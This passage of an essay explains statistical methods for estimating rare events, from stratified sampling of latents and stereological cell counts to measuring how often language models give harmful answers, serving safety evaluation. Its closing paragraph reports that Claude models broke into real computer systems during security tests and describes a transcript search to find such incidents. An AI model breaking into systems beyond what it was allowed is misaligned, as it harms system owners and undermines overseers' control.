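The simplest way to use such a score is stratified sampling, which divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. *Assessing particle and fiber toxicology in the respiratory system* recommends either stratified sampling or the proportionator when lung damage is concentrated in certain places.

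In an invented example, a dictionary has 1,000,000 latents, of which 1,000 are targets, and a researcher can inspect 2,000 latents. A language model screens all the explanations and flags 10,000 latents, 800 of which are targets. The other 200 targets are among the 990,000 latents it didn't flag.

With a simple random sample of 2,000, her standard error is about 707. With strata, she estimates the number of targets in each group separately and adds the two estimates. If group h has N_h latents, a share p_h of targets and n_h inspections, the variance is approximately

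Σ N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h.

She gets the smallest variance when moving one inspection from either group to the other would no longer help. That happens when each n_h is proportional to

N_h × √[p_h(1 − p_h)],

a rule known as Neyman allocation. This quantity is about 2,713 for the flagged latents and 14,070 for the rest, so she should inspect 323 flagged latents and 1,677 unflagged ones. The standard error is then the sum of the two numbers divided by √2,000, or about 375.

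| Flagged latents inspected | Unflagged latents inspected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,980 | 684 |
| 323 | 1,677 | 375 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 453 |
| 1,800 | 200 | 997 |

The best split assigns most of the inspections to latents that almost certainly aren't targets, because the 200 targets the screen missed account for 84% of the variance even then. If the researcher follows her instinct and spends 1,800 inspections on the flagged latents, her estimate is worse than if she had no screen at all.

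For the same reason, she would benefit more from a screen that misses fewer targets than from one that raises fewer false alarms. A stricter screen that flagged only 1,000 latents and still caught 800 targets would lower the best standard error only to about 325. A looser screen that flagged 20,000 latents but caught 980 targets would lower it to about 196.

She doesn't know the shares p_h in advance, so she has to guess or estimate them from a pilot sample. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), which applies this kind of design to model evaluation, proves that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed strata and any fixed split of the inspections that puts at least one in each stratum.

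Her estimated standard error is less trustworthy, because with the best split she has a 71% chance of finding no targets among the unflagged latents. If that happens, she will report about 800 targets with an estimated standard error of about 150 instead of 375. She should then also report that, with 95% confidence, the unflagged latents include at most about 1,770 targets. If she does find one there, it adds 590 to her estimate.

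### Basu's elephants

The statistician Debabrata Basu made up a story, *The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971), about what such weights can do. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. An elephant called Sambo was of average weight three years earlier, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this isn't a random sample. They agree on a design that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900.

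They draw Sambo, as expected. The owner wants to multiply his weight by 50, but the multiplier under the Horvitz–Thompson rule is 100/99. If they had drawn Jumbo, the biggest elephant, it would have been 4,900.

Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the true total is 200 tonnes. The estimate is about 4 tonnes if they draw Sambo and 19,600 tonnes if they draw any other elephant. The expected value of the estimate is exactly 200 tonnes, but *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) stresses that the estimate is far from the truth in every possible sample.

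The design is bad because its selection probabilities are unrelated to the elephants' weights. Sambo weighs about as much as each of the others but is 4,851 times as likely to be drawn. Counts of cells or latents can go wrong in the same way. Gardi and colleagues found that an occasional insulin-producing cell in a low-scoring field gave an extremely high estimate. The researcher who inspects 1,800 flagged latents and only 200 of the rest has nearly the same problem, since each target she finds among the unflagged latents counts as 4,950 targets in her estimate.

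### Keeping the weights under control

One remedy is to give every object a minimum probability of selection before drawing the sample. Gardi and colleagues suggest adding a constant to every score. A researcher could also make a tenth of her draws uniformly at random and the rest by score. No object's weight can then be more than ten times its weight under uniform sampling, so for a rare property her standard error can be at most about 3.2 times as large as under uniform sampling, however bad the score is. Neither method causes bias. If the score is good, though, she wastes some inspections on unpromising objects. Stratification has the same advantage and drawback, as long as she inspects enough latents in every group.

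Reducing large weights after drawing the sample biases the estimate. If the researcher with the best split counts each unflagged target as 100 instead of 590, her estimates will average about 834 instead of 1,000. They will also vary much less, and their typical distance from the truth will fall from 375 to about 232. That might be sensible for a single study, but averaging many such studies would not remove the bias, and a screen that missed more targets would increase it without anyone noticing.

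Another remedy is a ratio estimator, which divides one weighted total by another so that extreme sampling weights partly cancel. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, describe the version that the statistician Jaroslav Hájek proposed in reply to Basu. Suppose the old weights on the circus's list add up to 180 tonnes. If Sambo is drawn and has grown from 3.6 to 4 tonnes, the estimate of the herd's current weight is 180 × 4/3.6, or 200 tonnes. Drawing Jumbo, who has grown from 5.4 to 6 tonnes, also gives 200. With only one elephant in the sample, the selection probabilities cancel completely.

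However, the estimate is biased by an amount that depends on how the elephants have grown. If Sambo has gained only 5% in weight while the others have gained 11%, the estimate will be 189 tonnes nearly every time, about 5% too low. With larger samples the bias is usually slight.

Without a list of old weights, Hájek's estimator divides by the sum of the selection weights, which gives a weighted average. Datta and Polson simulated this with probabilities of observation between 0.01 and 0.99. The average squared error of Hájek's estimator was about a quarter of Horvitz–Thompson's when the outcome was common (60% to 90% of the time), and about 63% of it when the outcome occurred 10% to 40% of the time. I expect almost no gain over Horvitz–Thompson for a very rare kind of latent, because nearly all the error comes from whether the few targets turn up in the sample.

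An estimator that ignored the weights did best in these simulations, but only when the chance of observing an outcome was unrelated to the outcome. Otherwise it was biased. A researcher who samples by a useful score deliberately makes the two related, and so can't leave out the weights.

A researcher can also use a cheap score to correct an estimate without changing which objects are sampled. Suppose a language model grades 10,000 answers and gives them an average of 0.70. People then grade a random 200 of these answers, and their grades average 0.05 lower than the model's grades for the same 200. The corrected estimate is 0.65, and it is unbiased even if the model's grades are poor. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) combines this correction with strata, for studies in which people check a language model's coding of documents. *Human Evaluation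 with Automatic Scores* (2026) lets the size of the correction depend on how well the scores track human judgement. The estimate stays unbiased if the researcher fixes that size without looking at the human grades, but may be biased if she fits it to those grades.

This works well when the scores are informative across the whole range, as they may be for the quality of answers. It helps much less with the 200 targets that the screen missed, because the researcher can correct for them only if some appear in her sample, and with 2,000 inspections they usually won't.

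## Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs

Developers can test a language model on only a tiny share of the conversations it will have in use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If one answer in a million were dangerous, ChatGPT would give about 2,500 dangerous answers a day.

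### Rare requests and rare answers

A behaviour can be rare because few requests lead to it, or because the model seldom shows it in response to any one request. The second kind is possible because a model normally picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far, so the same request can get different answers. The overall rate is the chance that an answer shows the behaviour, averaged over all the requests people send. A rate of one in a million could mean that one request in a million always gets a poison recipe, or that every request has a one-in-a-million chance of getting one.

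To estimate the overall rate, a tester should use a new random request for each answer, because repeated answers to one request, like several prompts from one task, are not independent evidence about that rate. But one answer per request gives little information about how safe the model is on a particular request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without using any tricks to get round the models' safeguards. When they took one greedy answer to each request, with the model always picking the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by both measures, the figures were 0.3%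 and 17.9%.

The 74% is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer, so most of the answers could still have been harmless. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each try has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 10,000 tries. The percentage depends on the number of tries and on any mistakes by the automatic judge that graded the answers. The ranking of the models can also change with the number of tries. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when Angell and colleagues drew only a few answers, but to more requests when they drew over 1,000. Estimating each request's chance of a harmful answer per try is more informative.

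That chance can depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing the meaning. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance for the worst of its 25 rewrites. Direct sampling can easily confirm the higher estimate but not the lower one, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a tester who tries only one wording of each request could badly misjudge the risk.

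### What direct sampling can rule out

The simplest test is to draw answers from the model and count how many show the behaviour. If the true rate is μ, the chance that n independent trials show no events is (1 − μ)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nμ). This falls to 5% when nμ is about 3. The result is known as the rule of three:

if n trials show no events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

If none of 10,000 answers is bad, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad answers is below 3 in 10,000. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that allows up to 750,000 bad answers a day. If a sample of n answers contains one bad answer instead of none, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

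Estimating the rate takes many more trials than putting a limit on it. As with rare latents, a relative error of 10% requires observing about 100 events.

| Rate | Clean trials needed to put the 95% limit at this rate | Trials needed to estimate this rate with a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

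*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure of about 100 billion answers for a one-in-a-billion event. Generating them at one per second would take about 3,200 years.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester draws 100 answers to each of 100 random requests and never sees the behaviour, she has 10,000 answers but only 100 independent requests. If some requests always lead to the behaviour and the rest never do, the upper limit on the share of requests that lead to it is 3%, not 0.03%.

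### Sampling from a modified copy

For a fixed request, a tester can reduce the number of answers she needs by importance sampling. She makes a modified copy of the model that shows the behaviour more often, draws answers from the copy, and weights each one to undo the change. This is the same idea as sampling latents with unequal probabilities, applied to answers. If the original model gives answer y with probability p(y) and the copy gives it with probability g(y), the estimate from N answers is

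μ̂ = (1/N) Σ p(yᵢ)/g(yᵢ), summed over the sampled answers that show the behaviour.

She can calculate both probabilities by running the answer through each model and multiplying the probabilities that model gives to the answer's tokens. The estimate is unbiased as long as the copy can give every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a request. It refuses 99.9% of the time, gives the harmful information as a story 0.08% of the time, and gives it as a list 0.02% of the time, so the true chance of harm is 0.1%. A modified copy of the model refuses 50% of the time, gives the story 40% of the time and gives the list 10% of the time. Both harmful answers are 500 times as common in the copy, so each has a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. A sample of 100 answers from the copy should include about 50 harmful ones, which give an estimate of 50 × 0.002/100, or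 0.1%. The standard error is a tenth of the estimate. Sampling the original model directly would take about 100,000 answers to reach the same precision.

Real copies match the original less closely. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000. Their estimates mostly agreed with those from direct samples of 10,000 answers per request. But they left out requests for which the direct sample contained no harmful answers, so the comparison does little to test estimates much below 1 in 10,000. Near that level, the direct estimate is based on only one or two harmful answers.

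Yang and colleagues tested 319 much rarer events on two small models. Most were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. These events don't matter for safety, but their probabilities can be estimated accurately without ever observing them. To do this, one samples text from the original model and adds up the target token's probability at each position, stopping if the target appears. If that probability is 1 in 10 billion at each of ten positions, the run contributes 1 in a billion, even though the target never appeared. The average over many runs is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, and its relative error was about 1% for the rarest events.

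For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the work of making the copy. In one group of ten such events, it needed about 1,100 answers once the copy existed, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. However, Yang and colleagues used a loose standard of accuracy, counting the answers needed for 95% of the estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth.

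The gains were much smaller for events that required three different tokens, reaching 35-fold when the tokens had to appear in a fixed order and 11-fold when any order would do. None of these events was rarer than about one in a million, and since the gains grew with rarity, they might be larger for rarer events. For the most common events, making the copy took more computing than it saved over direct sampling. A dangerous answer can take many forms, so it is probably more like the three-token events than a single token, and the 800-fold gain is probably too optimistic for most safety tests.

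### Weights that hide their own failure

Suppose the tester's copy had learned to give the harmful information mainly as a list. It would refuse about half the time, give the list half the time, and give the story only once in 100,000 answers. The list would then have a weight of 0.0004, and the story would have a weight of 80.

No story appears in 99.9% of samples of 100 answers. In those samples, the tester finds about 50 lists and estimates the chance of harm at 0.02%, a fifth of the true value. All 50 lists have the same weight, so her calculated standard error is only about 10% of her estimate, just as it was with the good copy. About once in 1,000 samples, a story appears and her estimate jumps to 80%. The average over all possible samples is exactly 0.1%, so the method is unbiased, but nearly every tester who used it would report a figure that is much too low and looks precise.

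Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error. Let r be the share of the copy's answers that show the behaviour. Then

(standard error / true chance)² = (1 − r + D) / (N × r),

where D measures how badly the copy distorts the relative frequencies of the different harmful answers. If a harmful answer makes up a share a of the original's harmful answers and a share b of the copy's, then D is the sum of a²/b over all harmful answers, minus 1. With the good copy, D is zero and r is ½, and 100 answers give a relative error of 10%. With the second copy, r is the same but D is about 32,000, and the relative error is about 2,500%. Direct sampling with 100 answers would have a relative error of about 320%.

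The harmful answers that add most to D also tend to be the least likely to appear in the sample. Halving the copy's chance of giving a harmful answer halves the chance that it appears in the sample, but doubles its contribution to D. The variance is finite if answers have limited length and the copy has some chance of giving every harmful answer. But the tester has no useful upper limit on the variance, because D could be extremely large and her sample might look the same.

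Long answers make this worse, because an answer's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token. If each token is 10% more likely under the original than under the copy, the weight is about 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 14,000 after 100. A few answers can then account for almost all of the total weight.

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each harmful answer in the sample. It falls when a few weights dominate. For the 50 lists it is 50, the best possible value, because the calculation leaves out the missing story. Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high even when D is arbitrarily large.

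Rare, huge overestimates also make methods hard to compare. An estimate of 100 times the truth adds 9,801 to the total of squared relative errors, while no underestimate can add more than 1. How good a method looks may therefore depend on whether one such estimate turned up in the test. Yang and colleagues avoid this by reporting the error that 95% of estimates stay within. This measure describes a typical result better but leaves out the worst 5% of errors.

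For behaviours that aren't extremely rare, the tester can check the copy by drawing answers from the original model. In 10,000 direct answers she should see about ten harmful ones, mostly stories, but her estimate of 0.02% would predict only two. For a behaviour that occurs once in a billion answers, this check would take billions of answers.

### Splitting promising answers

A tester can avoid modifying the model by using splitting, which copies promising answers while the model is still writing them. Liu and colleagues use a version called a weighted ensemble, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind.

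The tester starts N answers to the same request and gives each a weight of 1/N. The original model extends every answer by some number of tokens, and then she sorts the partial answers into groups, for example by how toxic they look so far. She decides how many answers each group should have next, usually about the same number for each, keeping the total at N. She fills each group's places by drawing at random from its current members, with probabilities proportional to their weights, so some members are copied several times and others are dropped. She then divides the group's total weight equally among the new members and lets the model continue. At the end, her estimate is the total weight of the answers that show the behaviour.

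Suppose a researcher has eight partial answers, each with a weight of 1/8, and two of them look suspicious. The suspicious group has a total weight of 1/4 and the harmless group 3/4. If she gives each group four of the eight places, each suspicious answer will have a weight of 1/16 and each harmless one 3/16. Twice as many answers now explore the suspicious direction, each with half the weight it had before. After several rounds, the answers closest to the rare behaviour can have very small weights, which allows a small sample to estimate a very small probability.

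To prove that the estimate is unbiased, Liu and colleagues multiply each partial answer's chance of eventually showing the behaviour by the answer's weight, then add up the products for all N answers. At the start, every answer is empty and the weights add up to 1, so the total is the true chance μ. At the end, each answer's chance is either 1 or 0, so the total is the tester's estimate. They then need to show only that no step changes the total on average.

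As the model adds tokens, an answer's chance of showing the behaviour may go up or down, but on average it stays the same. For example, a 2% chance might rise to 4% half the time and fall to 0% the other half. Redrawing doesn't change the average either. If the two suspicious answers have chances of 2% and 0%, together they contribute 1/8 × 2%, or 0.25%, to the estimate. Each of the four new answers is equally likely to be a copy of either one, so its average chance is 1%, and together the four contribute 4 × 1/16 × 1%, which is also 0.25%. This holds for any grouping and any number of places, provided that every non-empty group keeps at least one place and the tester doesn't use information from later in the answers.

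The proof holds even for a completely random grouping, which Liu and colleagues also tested. They asked a small model to continue a children's story about a girl who finds an old cabinet, and estimated the chance that a classifier would rate the continuation as highly toxic. Direct sampling of about a million continuations gave an estimate of 1.24 in 100,000. Each run of the weighted ensemble used 14,336 samples. In the table, the gain is the number of samples direct sampling would need for the same error, divided by the number the weighted ensemble needs. The first row is calculated from the direct estimate.

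| Grouping | Runs that returned zero | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct sampling) | about 84% | 1 |
| Random | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity of the text so far | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| The model's activations at first, then toxicity | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Random grouping was worse than no grouping, because redrawing the answers added noise without directing the sampling anywhere useful. Grouping by toxicity alone seldom gave an estimate of zero, but its estimates varied so widely that it would still need more than twice as many samples as direct sampling. The toxicity score early in a story predicts little about how the story will end.

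Liu and colleagues tried several groupings on this prompt. The best one halved the number of samples needed, but its estimates still had a standard deviation of about 160% of the true chance. Because it was the best of several on this prompt, the gain might be smaller on a new one. Its average estimate differed from the direct estimate by only 4%, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since the direct estimate came from about 13 toxic continuations and has an error of nearly 30%.

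On Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues tested harmful requests with 1,024 samples per run. For disinformation, where about 2.6% of direct answers were harmful, the weighted ensemble's estimates varied by 0.52 percentage points between runs. Direct sampling with the same number of answers would have a standard error of about 0.50 points, so the ensemble showed no clear gain. For illegal goods, where the rate was 0.25%, the ensemble's estimates varied by 0.07 points, compared with a standard error of about 0.16 for direct sampling. These figures come from only five runs each, but they suggest the method helps more when the behaviour is rarer.

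A clearer advantage is that the tester can reuse the answers if she changes her definition of the behaviour. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for one story after collecting their samples, which raised the true chance from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Most versions of the weighted ensemble gave estimates within about 2% of the new figure. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original behaviour underestimated it by about 60%, because they had seldom produced the milder answers that now counted.

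Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use another method from statistical physics. They repeatedly make local changes to sampled texts, favouring texts with higher scores, and then correct for this bias. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to their token events, it worked for moderately rare ones but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. This may be because local changes seldom lead from an ordinary text to an isolated group of texts that contain the event.

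### Methods that accept some bias

An unbiased method that nearly always returns zero is not much use for a single test, so some researchers prefer methods that give a stable answer with some bias. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared biased and unbiased methods for behaviours that are rare over inputs. The models always chose the most probable next token, and the inputs were random strings, such as English words in random order. The methods estimated how often a model would choose a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model 65,536 times.

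They used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. Their main alternative, which doesn't need to find such an input, splits each of the model's activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial activations that would make the model choose the token. For example, if the model chooses the token only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high once in 10,000 inputs, the sample will contain six or seven examples of each. The method will then estimate a chance of about 1 in 100 million, even if no input in the sample makes both parts high at once.

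This works if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be related at their extremes. If the second part were high half the time when the first was, the true chance would be 1 in 20,000, about 5,000 times the estimate, and more samples would not correct the error.

Importance sampling did better in this comparison, but many of its estimates were zero, which gave an infinite penalty under the chosen measure of error. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester with a real model wouldn't know.

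They also describe a case in which searching for examples is hopeless. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output, but anyone can estimate the chance of that output as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random. If some dangerous behaviour of a language model were equally hard to trigger on purpose, the only way to estimate how often it occurs might be to make an assumption about the model's internals.

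Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a measure that handles zeros without the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to give estimates that were too high. They added a splitting method that works on activations. It breaks a small probability into steps, so a chance of 1 in 100 million might become eight steps of 1 in 10 each. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to producing the token and makes varied copies of them. The copies come from a distribution fitted to real activations, so a poor fit biases the estimate. For some tokens in hexadecimal strings, a poor fit made the estimate far too low.

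Which method came out best depended on how heavily the measure penalised underestimates. With roughly equal penalties for guesses that were too high and too low by the same factor, the new method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. With heavier penalties for low guesses, recombination beat it. The measure that Wu and Hilton used was of the second kind:

penalty = p/e − log(p/e) − 1,

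where p is the true probability and e is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs about 6.7, while one ten times too high costs about 1.4. This may suit a tester who is deciding whether to release a dangerous model. But a high score on such a measure may only show that a method's bias is in the safer direction, and on another model the bias might be reversed.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

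A tester may also want to know how bad the worst request will be once many more people use the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the riskiest requests in a small test. They estimated each request's chance of producing the behaviour and looked at how the highest chances grew with the number of requests. If P(n) is the chance that only one request in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

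−log P(n) = C / nᵏ,

and find C and k from the ten riskiest requests. The formula comes from extreme-value theory, which shows that the highest values in a large sample tend to follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies here.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has more than a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has more than a 10⁻² chance. The exponent halves, from −4 to −2, when the requests considered are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one request in 10,000 will have more than a 10⁻¹ chance, and one in 100,000 will have more than about a 32% chance. The tester would expect such requests in a large deployment, although no request in her test had more than a few per cent chance of producing the behaviour.

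The forecast depends heavily on a few requests. If the figure for one in 1,000 had been 10⁻³, the exponent would have shrunk by only a quarter, and the forecast for one in 100,000 would have been about 2%. Using ten requests instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on model-written requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 requests for each substance. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The forecasts were too low, which would falsely reassure a developer, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method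 that fitted a curve to all the requests.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute but leaves out other wordings of the same information. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They randomly split 7,725 rewritten requests, used 30% to predict the highest chances among the other 70%, and reported that the predictions were accurate. This was an easier test, because rewrites of the same original request could be in both groups, and the second group was only about twice the size of the first.

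Risk also comes from the many requests that are each less likely than the worst one to produce the behaviour. If 90,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it, there is a 59% chance that at least one will do so. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk by drawing chances for the new requests partly from the test results and partly from the fitted curve.

Both forecasts assume that new requests come from the same source as the test requests, and that the riskiest new requests continue the pattern seen in the test. A model might respond dangerously to one unusual phrase that appears in a millionth of requests and is unrelated to anything in the test, and the ten riskiest test requests would not reveal this. The rule of three does not assume such a pattern, but 900 requests with no dangerous answers would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one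 request in 300 gets a dangerous answer.

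## Errors that random sampling does not remove

Random sampling protects a count against bias in choosing which objects to examine, but not against mistakes in examining them. An anatomist who overlooks one cell in ten will get totals 10% too low on average, however well she places her sections. Stereologists argued for years about how large such errors are in practice.

### The dispute over the optical disector

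The argument centred on the optical disector, a faster form of the disector. The anatomist uses one thick slice instead of two thin ones and focuses the microscope down through it, counting each cell as it comes into focus. The method spread after 1988, but for about ten years nobody compared its counts with a complete reconstruction of the tissue. Many advocates saw no need to, since the method was unbiased by design, and some wanted to judge other methods by its results.

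Researchers finally made the comparison in the late 1990s and found that the optical disector could be substantially biased even when they followed the recommended procedure. One cause was uneven shrinkage; shrinkage by the same proportion at every depth would not have biased the estimate. Anatomists usually leave a guard zone of at least 4 micrometres uncounted at the top and bottom of a slice, because cells there may be damaged or hard to recognise. In a slice 20 micrometres thick, that leaves at most 12 micrometres, or 60% of the depth, so the anatomist divides her count by 0.6. If laboratory processing has distorted the tissue so that this middle part holds only 45% of the cells, her estimate will be 25% too low.

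This distortion occurred in slices embedded in paraffin or resin, but apparently not in frozen ones. Counting the full depth of the slice avoids the problem, but the knife cuts through cells at the surface, and the small fragments it leaves, known as lost caps, can fall out or go unnoticed. Some stains also don't soak all the way through a thick slice, so the anatomist can't see every cell.

The errors can be large. Teams that used the optical disector on the same structure in the same species reported totals that differed by a factor of two or three. A team that counts 150 cells expects a sampling error of about 8%, so sampling can't explain the disagreement, although some of it may come from differences in where the teams drew the structure's borders. Older methods had produced disagreements of similar size. In the comparison that Bjerke and colleagues cite, however, stereology came very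 close to a full reconstruction.

The disector is proven to give an unbiased estimate if every cell has the same known chance of being in the counted region and the anatomist recognises every cell there. Guard zones in a distorted slice break the first condition, and lost caps break the second. Older methods can also suffer from poor tissue, and they need assumptions about cell shape as well, which is a good reason to prefer the disector when nothing else is known. But the proof doesn't show whether a particular anatomist's slices meet its conditions.

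A researcher can check her cell counts for error by calibrating her method. She takes five to ten consecutive slices, traces about 100 cells through them one by one, and compares the result with her usual disector count of the same tissue. If the disector gives 85 where the tracing gives 100, her counts are about 15% too low. Researchers used a similar check to correct counts of nerve cells in rabbits as early as 1896.

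### When the judge makes mistakes

Misjudging a latent or a model answer is the equivalent of overlooking a cell. Even when Oikarinen and colleagues had crowd workers label images for five neurons with clear concepts, the workers' individual answers disagreed with the images' category labels 13% of the time.

Suppose a judge makes mistakes at this rate in both directions, and 1% of the latents in a dictionary have some property. The judge will correctly accept 87% of that 1%, and wrongly accept 13% of the other 99%. The apparent share is

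0.01 × 0.87 + 0.99 × 0.13 = 13.7%.

The judge wrongly accepts about 15 latents for every one it rightly accepts. A researcher would therefore report that about 2.3 million of the dictionary's 16.8 million latents have the property, when 168,000 do. A larger random sample would make her more confident in this estimate without correcting the error.

If she knows how often the judge is wrong, she can correct the estimate. Let Se be the judge's sensitivity, the share of latents with the property that the judge accepts, and Sp the specificity, the share of latents without it that the judge rejects. If p is the true share and q the apparent one, then

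q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With both rates at 87%, this turns 13.7% back into 1%. The correction has a price, though, because dividing by Se + Sp − 1 also magnifies the random error in q. For n latents drawn at random, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

q(1 − q) / [n × (Se + Sp − 1)²].

With 1,600 latents, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the share she is trying to measure. The corrected estimate will be negative about one time in five. With a perfect judge, the same sample would give a standard error of 0.25 points. She would need about 35,000 latents to match that with the imperfect judge.

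Sampling more latents won't help if she has the wrong value for the judge's specificity. Suppose she assumes that the judge wrongly accepts 13% of latents without the property, but the real figure is 14%. Her corrected estimate will average 2.3% instead of the true 1%. If the real figure is 12%, it will average slightly less than zero. She would therefore need to know this rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point, and a test on five neurons with clear concepts can't establish it that precisely for other kinds of judgement. The 13% also combines wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, which may not be equally common.

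Using several judges helps if their mistakes are independent. If each judge is wrong 13% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 4.6% of the time, and the majority of nine 0.3%. For a property that 1% of latents have, the apparent share falls to 5.5% with three judges and 1.3% with nine. But judges often make the same mistakes. For example, if most people mistake a salamander for a lizard, the majority of nine judges probably will too.

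Oikarinen and colleagues combined workers' answers using Bayes' rule, which accounts for how rare the concept is. If 1% of images show lizards and all three workers report one in an image, the chance that it is there is about 75%. If only two of the three report one, the chance is about 6%, although a majority vote would count the lizard as present. This method needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

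The method works well for deciding about individual images, but it is risky for counting, because the researcher has to assume a value for the share she wants to estimate. Suppose she assumes 1%, uses three judges per latent and averages the resulting probabilities. If the true share is 1%, her estimate will be right on average. If it is 5%, her estimate will average only 3.0%, and if it is 0.1%, her estimate will average 0.54%.

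### Checking a random part carefully

A safer approach, similar to the anatomist's calibration, is to have a quick judge, such as a language model, label every object and a careful judge check a random sample of them. Statisticians call this double sampling. When the quick judge is a machine learning model, the method is often called prediction-powered inference. It uses the correction described earlier for the case where a model grades answers and people regrade some of them.

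Let f be 1 if the quick judge accepts an object and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the careful judge's verdict in the same form. The estimate is

λ × (average of f over all objects) + (average of y − λf over the checked objects).

Because the checked objects are a random sample, the second average equals the true share minus λ times the quick judge's share, apart from chance error. Adding the first term cancels the part with λ, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, however inaccurate the quick judge is. Setting λ to 1 applies the full correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the quick judge.

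Suppose the quick judge accepts 13.7% of the dictionary. Among 2,000 latents drawn at random, it accepts 13.9% and the careful judge accepts 1.1%. The full correction subtracts the difference of 12.8 points from 13.7%, which gives an estimate of about 0.9% with a standard error of about 0.75 points. Using the careful judge's 1.1% alone would have given a standard error of about 0.22 points. Including the quick judge makes the estimate less precise because its false alarms cause nearly all the variation in the correction.

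The table shows when using a quick judge reduces the variance of the estimate. It assumes that the quick judge's error rate is the same in both directions. The variance is given as a multiple of the variance from the careful judge alone, so a figure below 1 is an improvement. The last column uses the value of λ that minimises the variance.

| Objects with the property | Quick judge's error rate | Full correction | Best λ |
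|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 13% | 1.32 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 13% | 11.5 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Even a mediocre quick judge can cut the number of careful checks by about half when the property is common, but the same reduction for a rare property requires a judge that is right 99% of the time. For rare properties, a quick judge is usually more useful for choosing which objects to check, as in stratified sampling.

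Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search that did not include random sampling. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and Anthropic searched for other cases. An initial scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

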